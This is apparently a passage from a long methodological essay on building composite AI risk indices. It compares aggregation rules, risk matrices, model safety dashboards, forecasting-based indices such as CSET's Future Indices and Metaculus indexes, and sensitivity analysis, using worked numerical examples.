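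The extreme values come from the bottom goalposts. A geometric mean responds to proportional changes in the scores, and a score close to zero can double with a tiny improvement. Zimbabwe's income was barely above the bottom goalpost. With today's goalposts, and income and life expectancy inside their ranges, the value of a year of life is:

value = income × ln(income / 100) / (life expectancy − 20)

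Using UNDP's figures, this gives about $340 for Benin, while an arithmetic mean of the same scores would give about $390. The two results are close because Benin's income score is far from zero.

In reply to an earlier round of this criticism, Rodríguez argued that the index measures people's capabilities, so nobody should read its trade-offs as the value of a life. He said that income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. He also thought the practical effect was small, since Africa's average fell from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that anyone who rejects perfect substitution already cares about trade-offs, because substitution is "all about its tradeoffs".

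Ravallion has the stronger argument, because any index's trade-offs determine which changes count as progress. However, *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* found that the Chakravarty index, which Ravallion preferred, had more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but produced less sensible rankings.

The same sensitivity near zero would affect an AI risk index. If the invented index had recorded 120 serious incidents in Year 3 instead of 220, its geometric mean would have been 29.7 instead of 46.5. With 100 serious incidents, the bottom goalpost, the geometric mean would have been zero, while the arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 53.3 to 45.8. A geometric mean of risk scores makes sense only if each bottom goalpost marks a level at which the harm could not happen.

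### Joint conditions and separate routes

Whether one low score should pull the total down depends on how the dimensions produce harm. A terrorist who wants to use AI to make a biological weapon needs a capable model, safeguards that fail and the right materials. The attack fails if any of these is missing, so a score near zero for one condition should bring the total near zero, as it does with a geometric mean.

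Biological attacks and cyberattacks, by contrast, are separate routes to harm. If the risk is 81 for biological attacks and 1 for cyberattacks, the geometric mean is 9, as though excellent cyber defences reduced the risk of a pandemic. The maximum or the reversed geometric mean is better here, because either one lets the worst risk dominate.

The INFORM Risk Index uses both kinds of rule. The European Commission runs it with UN and humanitarian partners, and it scores 191 countries on their risk of humanitarian crises. JRC's *INFORM Risk Methodology*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the formula for the total:

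risk = (hazard and exposure)^(1/3) × vulnerability^(1/3) × (lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

This is a geometric mean of the scores for three conditions, all of which are needed for a disaster. A cyclone causes no disaster if it never reaches people, if the people in its path are not vulnerable, or if the country can cope perfectly. A zero on any dimension therefore makes the risk score zero.

*JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) describes how the index's builders emphasise the higher risks at its lower levels. They reverse the scores, take the geometric mean and then reverse the result. For two hazards scored 8 and 2 out of 10, this gives 6, compared with 5 for the arithmetic mean and 4 for an ordinary geometric mean. The method suits hazards such as earthquakes and wars, since a country without earthquakes can still have a war.

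The geometric mean of the three dimensions gives a higher total risk to countries with balanced scores than to countries with uneven scores and the same average. A country with 5 on every dimension has a risk of 5, while one with 9, 5 and 1 has a risk of 3.6. The index's auditors describe the effect the wrong way round, as favouring balanced countries, so builders of an AI risk index should test their rule on a few made-up cases before adopting it.

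The invented index fits neither pattern neatly. Harm generally requires both high capability and a safeguards gap, because weak AI is mostly harmless and strong safeguards can contain a capable model. Rivalry makes harm more likely, but accidents can happen without it. Incidents are harm that has already occurred. A better design would first combine the conditions within each route to harm, then combine the routes, as INFORM does with its hazards.

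### Which averages suit which scales

The units of the indicators also limit which averages make sense. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* illustrates this with two kinds of pollution in the Netherlands. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean of the two figures fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have eased.

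Phosphorus and nitrogen both over-fertilise water, and a kiloton of phosphorus does as much damage as ten kilotons of nitrogen. The phosphorus can therefore be recorded just as validly as 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen equivalent. The arithmetic mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650, so pollution seems to have worsened. The geometric mean falls by 1.8% in either unit, because changing the units multiplies both years' means by the same factor.

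Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which rules pass this test in general. They call an index meaningful if no permitted change of units can alter which of two situations it ranks higher. The main results, which Welsch restates, are these:

| Variables | Example | Rules that work |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary zeros, separate units | Temperatures, each on its own scale | None that uses more than one variable |
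| Arbitrary zeros, shared unit | Heights in metres above different starting levels | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| True zeros, separate units | Masses of different pollutants | Weighted geometric mean |
| True zeros, shared unit | Amounts of money | Many, including all power means |
| A mixture of the first and third rows | Temperature and a pollutant | None that uses more than one variable |

(The results assume that the index responds smoothly to its variables and that the variables with true zeros are all positive.)

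Ebert and Welsch (2003), in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, give an example in which Berlin warms from 20°C to 30°C while New York cools from 27.5°C to 18°C. The average of the two temperatures rises slightly in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, but their product falls in Celsius and rises in kelvins.

The invented index belongs in the last row at best, because hours and incidents have true zeros but the expert ratings are only ordinal. Strictly, any rule for combining these variables depends on arbitrary choices of scale.

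Normalisation doesn't remove this difficulty and can also take away the geometric mean's advantage. From Year 2 to Year 3, the length of task that AI can complete rises from 8 hours to 32, and incidents fall from 300 to 220. The geometric mean of those raw figures rises by 71%, whether the builders count in hours or minutes. The geometric mean of the two normalised scores stays at exactly 50, because the logarithms and the bottom goalposts change the proportions. Builders therefore cannot cite Ebert and Welsch's theorem to defend a geometric mean of min–max scores.

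A geometric mean limits substitution between things people want more of, but not between harms such as pollutants. Welsch calls it "relatively 'prudent'" because he mistakenly applies the first case to pollution. Under a geometric mean, a country can always offset a tenfold rise in one pollutant by cutting another to a tenth of its level. This may be impossible under an arithmetic mean, because the country may have too little of the second pollutant left to cut.

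*Measuring the Immeasurable* (Böhringer and Jochem, 2007) reviewed sustainability indices used in policy and judged them "rather useless if not misleading" for policy advice because they failed basic scientific requirements. That seems too harsh as a general verdict on composite indices. Ebert and Welsch require a ranking to stay the same under every permitted change of scale, but an index with published goalposts can support a narrower conclusion, that risk rose given those goalposts, which readers who accept the goalposts can use.

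The problem disappears if the indicators share a unit of harm. Scientists can add different greenhouse gases because they know how much warming each causes. For AI risk, the common unit could be expected deaths or dollars. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government have insurers price severe AI risks, as it already does with hypothetical terrorist attacks. Index builders could add these prices together, but the total would cover only losses that insurers can express in money.

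### Pairwise comparison

Pairwise methods avoid the problem of units by using only the order of the values. They compare two years on each dimension, and the year that is worse on more dimensions counts as riskier. In the invented index, Year 2 is riskier than Year 1 by three dimensions to one, and it ties with Year 3 at two each. These methods suit expert ratings, but they count a large jump in capability the same as a tiny one.

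The results can also contradict each other. Welsch gives an example with three pollutants:

| Period | Pollutant 1 | Pollutant 2 | Pollutant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Period 2 is worse than period 1 on two of the three pollutants, and period 3 is worse than period 2 on two of the three, but period 3 is better than period 1 on two of the three. This is a serious defect for an annual series, because an index that compared each year with the one before would show pollution rising twice, even though it is lower in period 3 than in period 1 by the same measure.

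### Risk matrices and adaptive attackers

Many organisations rate a risk's likelihood and impact in a few categories, then look up the combination in a coloured grid called a risk matrix. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2008 that such a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the boundary between "low" and "high" is 50% for likelihood and 50 lives for losses. A 45% chance of losing 45 lives is low on both, while a 55% chance of losing 5 lives is high on likelihood. The matrix ranks the second risk higher, although the expected loss from the first is more than seven times as large.

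Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when frequent events tend to be mild and rare events severe. AI risk probably has that pattern, with many small incidents and a few possible catastrophes.

Multiplying category numbers makes the problem worse. On scales from 1 to 5, a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1 give the same product as a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5. With the severity levels from MIT's expert survey, near-certain minor injuries would score the same as an unlikely event that killed over a million people.

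*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores the risk of AI systems in use. It multiplies likelihood by impact for 29 groups of technical vulnerability, then passes the result through an exponential curve that gives severe outcomes extra weight. It then adjusts the score for factors such as governance and the place of deployment. The curve reduces the problem of ties, but its steepness is another choice that needs to be justified.

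Cox also criticised the formula threat × vulnerability × consequence, which the Federation of American Scientists applies to AI. One objection is that the factors can be correlated. If threat and vulnerability are both 0.9 half the time and both 0.1 the other half, each averages 0.5, and the product of the averages is 0.25, but the average of the product is 0.41.

The other objection is that attackers respond to defences. Suppose criminals can misuse either of two AI models:

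| | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 50 | 9 |

The total is 49. If A's developer cuts its vulnerability to 0.1 and the threats stay the same, the formula gives a new total of 17. But criminals who find A harder to misuse may move to B. If the two threat values swap, the total is 38, so the formula has overstated the benefit by almost a factor of three. Threat depends partly on vulnerability, and an analyst who estimates the two separately will miss this. Cox proposed modelling attackers' decisions explicitly. This objection matters less for accidents, because they involve no attacker who chooses a target.

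### Scores for individual AI models

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, score 18 AI models on the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. These are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A high score means a safer model. Users of the dashboard can adjust the score for capability with a slider:

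score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the model's safety score, c is its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and w is the weight on capability. The total depends only on safety when w = 0 and only on lack of capability when w = 1. With w = 0.5, a model with safety 90 and capability 60 scores √(90 × 40) = 60, the same as a model with safety 60 and capability 40.

The tie is hard to defend because harm of this kind generally requires a model to have both the capability and the propensity to cause it. The geometric mean of capability and lack of safety treats these as joint conditions. It gives a risk of √(60 × 10) = 24.5 for the first model and √(40 × 40) = 40 for the second, so the second is clearly riskier.

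The formula on the dashboard instead gives a bad score to any model that is either capable or unsafe. At any setting between the slider's two ends, a model with perfect safety and a capability of 100 scores zero, and so does a model with no safety and hardly any capability. Someone who expects attackers to get round every safeguard might still want to mark down capable models. But on that view capability makes poor safety worse, so a model that can do very little should not get the lowest possible score.

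The dashboard also offers two ways of combining test results. Emmerson and colleagues took 1,188 items from 19 public tests and presented each one in several reworded forms and inside a realistic scenario. The average option uses all the responses, while the worst-case option averages only a model's lowest score on each item.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | −14.8 |
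| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | −22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | −36.6 |

Gemma and Llama tie on their average scores, but Llama's worst-case score is more than 14 points worse. The worst case is more relevant to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies. The average is more informative about ordinary use.

Worst-case scores depend on how many attempts the testers make. A model that fails 10% of the time at random would score 90 on a pass-or-fail test with one attempt per item, but 59 if the testers took the worst of five attempts. Rewording an item can also change what it tests. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of reworded items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the reworded items on manipulation did. One faulty rewording can determine an item's worst-case score, but it has less effect on an average.

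Even the worst-case option lets a high score on one item or risk offset a low score on another. On the dashboard, xAI scores 59.6 and Z.ai 59.3. If companies were ranked by their lowest score among the four risks, Z.ai would lead xAI by 48.1 to 41.4.

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, publishes a Risk Index for models from 15 developers. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest score that any model had reached was 17% higher than a year earlier for chemical risks, 31% higher for cyberattacks, 38% higher for biological risks and 50% higher for loss of control. These percentages depend on where the scale's zero lies, and Concordia AI's announcement gives no formula for the index, so they are difficult to interpret.

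A record score can never fall, even if every new model is safer than the last. It also gives little information about the typical model, and the GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk throughout. The maximum is still a sensible choice for misuse, since an attacker needs only one suitable model and old ones often remain available.

Concordia AI also reports a "Risk Pareto Frontier", which needs no weights. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. If the two models that tied at 60 on the European dashboard's formula were the only ones, both would be on the frontier, since one is more capable and the other less safe. The frontier identifies models that deserve attention without ranking them.

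### Combining probabilities

Probabilities have rules of their own, and a builder who uses them has less freedom. If several events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is:

1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is one minus the product of the chances of avoiding each one. This formula is similar to the reversed geometric mean, but without the root. MIT's experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Eighteen independent risks of exactly 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. An arithmetic mean would give 10%, which is the average risk and doesn't measure the combined risk.

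AI risks are unlikely to be independent, however, because the same developments drive many of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that safeguards fail across the industry. In that case each of the 18 risks has a 40% chance of occurring, and otherwise each has a 2.5% chance. Every risk still has a 10% chance overall. If the risks are independent within each case, the results are as follows:

| | Fully independent | Shared cause |
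|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | 85% | 49% |
| Chance of five or more | 3% | 18% |

The shared cause makes it much more likely that no catastrophe happens, but also that several happen together. Reporting only the probability of at least one catastrophe would make the world with the shared cause look safer, although societies might recover from one catastrophe but not from five.

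If eighteen risks each have a 10% probability and nothing is known about how they depend on each other, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. To narrow that range, index builders have to ask experts what causes the risks share and how likely each risk would be if those causes occurred.

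## Building the index from forecasts

So far, the invented index describes only past years. Its builders could instead ask forecasters about future years and use their answers as the scores. At the end of Year 3, for instance, they could ask how likely it is that Year 5 will have more than 300 serious incidents. An index built this way can rise before anybody is hurt, and everyone can later check the forecasts against the Year 5 count.

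Forecasters have mostly shown their skill on narrow questions that get a clear answer within a year or so, rather than on broad ones such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded the Good Judgment Project, which won a US intelligence tournament on narrow questions of this kind. Tetlock and two colleagues later wrote that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions". *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) set out to solve this problem. Tetlock's proposal was to ask clusters of small questions that together bear on a big one. For example, the amount of trade between the US and China is easy to look up and bears on whether tensions between them have risen, which can't be looked up directly.

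### CSET's Future Indices

Page and colleagues tried a simplified version of this idea at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Their forecasting site, Foretell, had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students. The method works like this:

1. *Write scenarios.* CSET described three versions of 2025. US–China tensions have risen in two of them, "Tense Economic-Security Balance", where the AI industry is booming, and "Domestic & Securitized", where it has declined. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions have eased and the industry is booming. (CSET dropped the fourth combination as unlikely.)
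2. *Break each scenario into predictors.* These are the trends that would lead to it, such as rising tensions or more military spending on AI research.
3. *Find metrics for each predictor.* For tensions, CSET chose trade, visas, public opinion and military flights.
4. *Ask the crowd.* Forecasters see a metric's past values and predict its future ones.
5. *Compare the forecast with the trend.* An algorithm projects the past values forward, and the gap between the two predictions shows how far the crowd expects the metric to leave its old path.

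To make the gaps comparable, CSET divides each one by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of the projection's confidence interval

The projection for US–China trade in 2021 was $647 billion, with an interval $156 billion wide. The crowd expected $505 billion, which is $142 billion less, so the departure towards lower trade is 142 / 156, or 0.9. The four metrics for tensions combine as follows:

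| Metric | Trend departure | Equal weights | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less trade between the US and China | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| Smaller share of O visas (for exceptional talent) going to Chinese nationals | 1.1 | 25% | 20% |
| More Americans with an unfavourable view of China | 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| More Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| **Rising US–China tensions** | | **0.6** | **0.8** |

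Page and colleagues offer the alternative weights as an example of what someone might choose if they thought trade mattered most and the incursions hardly mattered.

### Scaling by departure from trend

This is another way of normalising, and it needs no goalposts. But it measures surprise, so a zero, as with z-scores, isn't necessarily safe.

Dividing by the interval width also makes the index less sensitive after a shock. In 2019, trade was $109 billion below its projection and the interval was $71 billion wide, so the departure was 1.5. The crowd expected a larger dollar gap for 2021, but it scored only 0.9 because the 2019 shock had made the series look more volatile and widened the interval. During a long crisis, an index scaled this way would gradually stop responding.

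For AI capability, the result depends on how the trend is defined. In the invented index, the longest task that AI can complete goes from 2 hours in Year 1 to 8 in Year 2 and 32 in Year 3. Suppose forecasters had correctly predicted the 32 at the end of Year 2. A straight line through the first two years gives 14 hours for Year 3, so their forecast would have been 18 hours above trend. A constant growth rate gives 32 hours, so their forecast would have matched the trend. Foretell's algorithm assumes an additive trend, like the straight line. Neither definition is wrong, but the index would show a warning only if it used the straight line.

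CSET's most extreme result was for the share of software engineering jobs that would allow remote work in early 2021. The crowd's forecast was 5.2 interval widths above trend, presumably because the pandemic had disrupted a fairly steady series. No other metric scored above 1.1.

Page and colleagues didn't average the predictors into a total for each scenario, because they thought a second round of averaging would magnify errors without adding insight. That was a wise decision, but the table below does show these totals, with each predictor counted as positive if it points towards a scenario and negative if it points away.

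| | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictors | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Remote work capped at 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Remote work left out | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The crowd expected tensions between the US and China to rise. With every predictor included, however, the most likely future is the one in which they ease, a result that comes entirely from job adverts.

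Page and colleagues argue that their method looks only for big changes, and that "the big changes should not be sensitive to debatable technical choices". Any sensible method would probably have flagged remote work as a big change. But an average also depends on the size of the change, so it is sensitive to debatable choices such as whether the index builder caps that size at 1 or enters it as 5.2.

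### How the forecasts turned out

The crowd's forecasts of US goods trade with China were too low. It expected $491 billion in 2020 and $505 billion in 2021, but the totals were roughly $560 billion and more than $650 billion, according to the US Census Bureau, whose data Foretell used. The plain projection was too high for 2020, at $622 billion, but very close for 2021.

With the real figure for 2021, the trade departure falls from 0.9 to about zero, and the tensions score falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The alternative weights, which had raised the score to 0.8, now lower it to 0.3, because they put half the weight on the metric the crowd got wrong.

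The scenarios were more accurate. CSET's preliminary reading was that tensions would rise, with a mild lean towards a booming AI industry. By 2025 the industry was booming, and the two governments spent much of that year imposing tariffs and export controls on each other. This one success is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the question had three possible answers and many people in 2020 expected relations to get worse. Trade also seems to have been a poor measure of tension, since it recovered in 2021 without any reconciliation.

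### Metaculus indexes

Metaculus uses the probabilities themselves instead of departures from trend. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes a scale from −100 to 100. An index's author picks a set of questions and gives each a weight, which is positive if a "yes" should raise the index and negative if a "yes" should lower it.

The first index was about readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Participants in a workshop at The Curve, a conference in November 2024, imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and that an oracle would answer three questions about the world just before its arrival. They suggested questions and debated them, trying to avoid any that overlapped or had obvious answers. Each participant then distributed ten points among the questions, and eight scored highest. Of the two that tied for first place,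 one was about laws requiring AI companies to keep to their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent, and the other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

Hickman calls the index a weighted average without giving a formula. One that fits the description and uses the whole scale is:

I = 100 × [w1·(2p1 − 1) + … + wn·(2pn − 1)] / (|w1| + … + |wn|)

Here p is the probability of a "yes" and w is the signed weight. On a positive question, a probability of 100% contributes fully towards 100 and a probability of 0% contributes fully towards −100. A probability of 50% contributes nothing.

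Two of the real questions show how it works, with invented weights of +1 and −1. One is Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier lab* on safety research, on January 1, 2030. In June 2026 its forecasters put the chance at 11%. The other is *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025), which stood at 75%:

I = 100 × [1 × (0.22 − 1) − 1 × (1.5 − 1)] / 2 = −64

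The second question had been at 60% the previous October. With that figure, and the first question still at 11%, the index would have been −49.

Much of the low score of −64 comes from how the questions were worded. The first question resolves "yes" only if *every* lab collaborates, while the second resolves "yes" if even one model goes unevaluated. If the workshop had asked whether *any* two labs would collaborate, the index would have been much higher for the same state of the world, so changes in the index are more informative than its level.

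Even the changes can mislead if the questions have a fixed deadline. If an event has a 20% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within four years is 59%. After two years without it, the chance for the remaining two is 36%, so an index would show a large fall in risk although the yearly danger hadn't changed. Asking about the next 12 months each time avoids this.

By July 2026 Metaculus had two other indexes, one on how quickly society adopts AI and one on threats to American democracy. The second is simpler than the readiness index. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, chose 39 events that would be bad signs for democracy, and the index is the plain average of their probabilities, according to Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025). Unlike most composite indices, it has a concrete meaning, which is the share of the events that forecasters expect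 to happen. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the figure for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then fell to 39%, so forecasters expected about 18 of the events at the peak and about 15 later. The average weights every event equally, so transferring a citizen to a prison abroad counts the same as a losing presidential candidate's refusal to concede.

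### Conditional trees

The workshop chose its questions by debate and a points budget. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried a more systematic method in *Conditional Trees*. They first fixed an "ultimate question", whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100, and then looked for earlier events whose outcomes would change people's answers to it.

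A conditional tree starts from someone's current estimate and branches at each earlier event, with a new estimate for "yes" and another for "no". A question is valuable if the new estimates differ a lot from the old one and the event has a realistic chance of happening. If U is the ultimate outcome and c the earlier event, the value of information is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

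D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a new estimate q and an old estimate p:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by its highest possible value, which is what a person would gain by learning the ultimate answer itself. The score is then the share of the uncertainty that a question would remove on average. These two invented questions are for someone who puts the ultimate outcome at 10%:

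| | Chance of "yes" | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate warning | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| Dramatic warning | 1% | 80% | 9.3% | 4% |

The dramatic event would change this person's mind far more if it happened, but it probably won't, so the moderate event is the better one to ask about.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these against popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. Most of the interview questions had already passed a screening by the same superforecasters, which biased the comparison in their favour. But the screening wasn't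 very good, because it had rejected the question that later ranked highest.

That question, on AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The best of the popular questions would remove 0.3%. If those ratings are roughly right, even a well-chosen set of near-term questions leaves most of the uncertainty about extinction unresolved.

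The ratings also depend on who gives them. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at about 0.25% on average, and a separate group of worried experts put it at 17%. Both groups rated the same 2030 question highest, one about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet. But such an event would multiply the superforecasters' estimate by about 13 and nearly double the experts'. In FRI's related *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, worried participants learned most from questions about progress in aligning AI with human aims, and sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power. Anyone who publishes an index that weights questions by their value of information therefore needs to state whose estimates it uses, or publish one version for each camp.

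Another difficulty is that two informative questions may give nearly the same information, so their values can't simply be added. To handle this overlap, McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about every combination of answers to four questions, which made 16 scenarios. The same method would need 256 scenarios for eight questions, the number in the readiness index.

Anyone who filled in a whole tree would no longer need an index, because multiplying the probability of each scenario by the chance of catastrophe in that scenario, and adding up the results, gives the overall chance of catastrophe without any weights. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public fill in a small tree with four of the most informative questions and the ultimate question. Hickman cites the method as an inspiration for the Metaculus indexes but wanted something faster, and allows weights that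 are "completely 'vibes-based'".

### Key risk indicators

In the AI risk newsletter *Minimizing Uncertainty*, Murray proposes a key risk indicator index for transformational AI and argues that the field can learn from how other industries manage risk. In finance and large companies, a key risk indicator is a measurement that tends to change before losses occur, such as the number of late loan repayments. Managers usually set a threshold in advance and decide what they will do if the indicator crosses it.

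Thresholds work well with forecasts because they give forecasters a question that can be resolved, such as "Will this indicator cross its threshold by the end of next year?" An index could report both the indicator's current value and the probability that it will cross. Like any cutoff, though, a threshold ignores how far past it the indicator goes. If the threshold is 300 serious incidents, a year with 301 resolves the same way as a year with 3,000.

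### Checking the forecasts

A forecast of 75%, unlike a rating for rivalry, can be scored once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. A 75% forecast scores 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. A low average over many questions shows skill. Builders should score each question separately, because an index can match the final share of "yes" answers and still be wrong about which events happen.

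The check covers the accuracy of the answers but not the choice of questions. Forecasters could be perfectly accurate on all eight readiness questions and the world could still be unready in some way that nobody asked about. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* points out that short-run forecasts help with long-run dangers only if the events they cover are precursors of those dangers. Whether extinction happens by 2100 will be known too late to show if they are.

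Turning a principle into a resolvable question can also introduce bias. One principle on Bright Line Watch's list is that large campaign contributions should not determine public policy. A question meant to capture it asks whether the government will approve a $5 billion merger after a related payment of $1 million to a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president. The Astral Codex Ten post objects that cryptocurrency has so far been a Republican route for such payments, so the question may detect Republican corruption more easily than Democratic corruption.

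The same post casts doubt on the index's figures for 2021 to 2024, which Metaculus filled in using questions written in 2025. People write questions about whatever worries them at the time, so earlier years tend to look calmer. Using a list of AI dangers drawn up today would likewise tend to make 2022 look calmer.

Page and colleagues admit that forecasters with a political goal could also manipulate the results, but think the potential benefits outweigh this risk. Metaculus combines forecasts with a median, which a few extreme answers barely move. But the question on collaboration between labs had only 51 forecasters, so 52 coordinated accounts could set a plain median to any value. Fewer might be enough on Metaculus, because it gives recent forecasts more weight.

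AI forecasters could help when too few people forecast a question, since they can answer hundreds of questions cheaply and update their forecasts every day. *AI forecasting in 2026* found them better than the public but still worse than the best human forecasters. An index that relied on them would use AI systems to assess how dangerous AI is, so publishing the human and AI forecasts separately would be sensible.

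According to the blog post, it would be better to have some of the questions on prediction markets as well. People bet real money there, and anyone who pushes a price too far loses money to those who correct it, so manipulation is expensive but still possible. For example, one question in the democracy index resolves "yes" if prices on two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, both imply more than a 20% chance that a major party nominates someone who has already won the presidency twice. Someone with enough money could push both prices above that threshold.

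## Testing whether the result depends on the choices

Until now, most changes to the invented index have altered one choice and left the others alone. Builders have to make all the choices together, though, and one choice can strengthen or reverse the effect of another. Two scales for capability, two sets of weights and two kinds of mean give eight versions of the invented index from the same data:

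| Capability scale | Weights | Mean | Year 2 | Year 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Equal | Arithmetic | 50 | 53.3 | +3.3 |
| Logarithmic | Safeguards gap doubled | Arithmetic | 50 | 47.7 | −2.3 |
| Logarithmic | Equal | Geometric | 50 | 46.5 | −3.5 |
| Logarithmic | Safeguards gap doubled | Geometric | 50 | 41.1 | −8.9 |
| Linear | Equal | Arithmetic | 40.3 | 44.8 | +4.5 |
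| Linear | Safeguards gap doubled | Arithmetic | 42.2 | 40.8 | −1.4 |
| Linear | Equal | Geometric | 34.3 | 40.8 | +6.5 |
| Linear | Safeguards gap doubled | Geometric | 37.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |

In a weighted geometric mean, the weights become exponents. With a weight of 0.4 for the safeguards gap and 0.2 for each of the others, the last row's score for Year 3 is 49.2^0.2 × 30^0.2 × 25^0.4 × 75^0.2 = 37.0.

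Risk rises from Year 2 to Year 3 in three versions, falls in four and stays level in one, so these data don't settle which year was riskier. The count depends on which versions go into the table, so the one extra fall is no reason to lean towards a fall. For example, if a builder thinks the ordinary geometric mean is wrong for risk scores and replaces it with the reversed one, risk rises in six of the eight versions.

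The comparison between Year 1 and Year 3 is much firmer, because risk rises in all eight versions, by between 1.5 and 25.2 points. The ranges of scores overlap, from 15.6 to 42.3 in Year 1 and from 37.0 to 53.3 in Year 3, so someone who compared only the ranges might doubt the rise. Builders who want to show a trend should therefore calculate the change within each version.

### Running thousands of versions

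A real index involves more choices than fit in a table, and some of them, such as weights, can take any value in a range. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis Techniques*, proposed a general method and tried it on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index. It works like this:

1. *List the choices.* The list should include everything a competent builder might have done differently, from the indicators and the estimates for missing data to the normalisation, weights and aggregation rule.
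2. *Give each choice a range.* For weights this is a span of numbers, and for the aggregation rule a short list of alternatives.
3. *Recompute the index many times.* In each run, a computer picks an option at random for every choice and calculates all the scores. This is a Monte Carlo simulation.
4. *Report the spread.* For each country or year, builders can publish the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of results. An index that ranks things needs this for ranks as well as scores.

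Lagüera González and Smallenbroek audited the INFORM Risk Index of humanitarian crises in 5,000 runs that varied the method for filling in missing data, the weights (by up to 25% either way) and a constant that INFORM adds to avoid zeros in its geometric means. Only nine of the 191 countries had a 90% range wider than one point on the ten-point scale. Seventeen countries fell most often into a different risk class from the published one, which the auditors call "an excellent result".

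However, 15 of those 17 countries moved to a higher class, including China, Iraq and the United Kingdom, and only Djibouti and Micronesia moved to a lower one. Cuba's range runs from its published score of 2.8 up to 3.4. Random weights should raise scores about as often as they lower them, so the upward shift probably comes from the missing data or the constant. It suggests that INFORM's official method gives some countries lower risk scores than reasonable alternatives would.

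The auditors listed six kinds of choice but varied only three, and they tried no mean other than the geometric one.

The width of the ranges largely determines how robust an index looks. Take the first version of the invented index, which rises by 3.3 points. Suppose a computer draws each of the four weights at random from a range centred on 25%, then rescales them to add up to 100%:

| Range for each weight before rescaling | Runs in which risk falls from Year 2 to Year 3 |
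|---|---|
| 18.75% to 31.25% | 4% |
| 12.5% to 37.5% | 20% |
| 0% to 50% | 34% |

The top row uses the same proportional range as the INFORM audit, and the rise looks solid there. In the bottom row, a third of the runs contradict it. It would be better to base the range on how much people disagree, for instance on the spread of experts' answers in a points budget, than on what auditors usually do.

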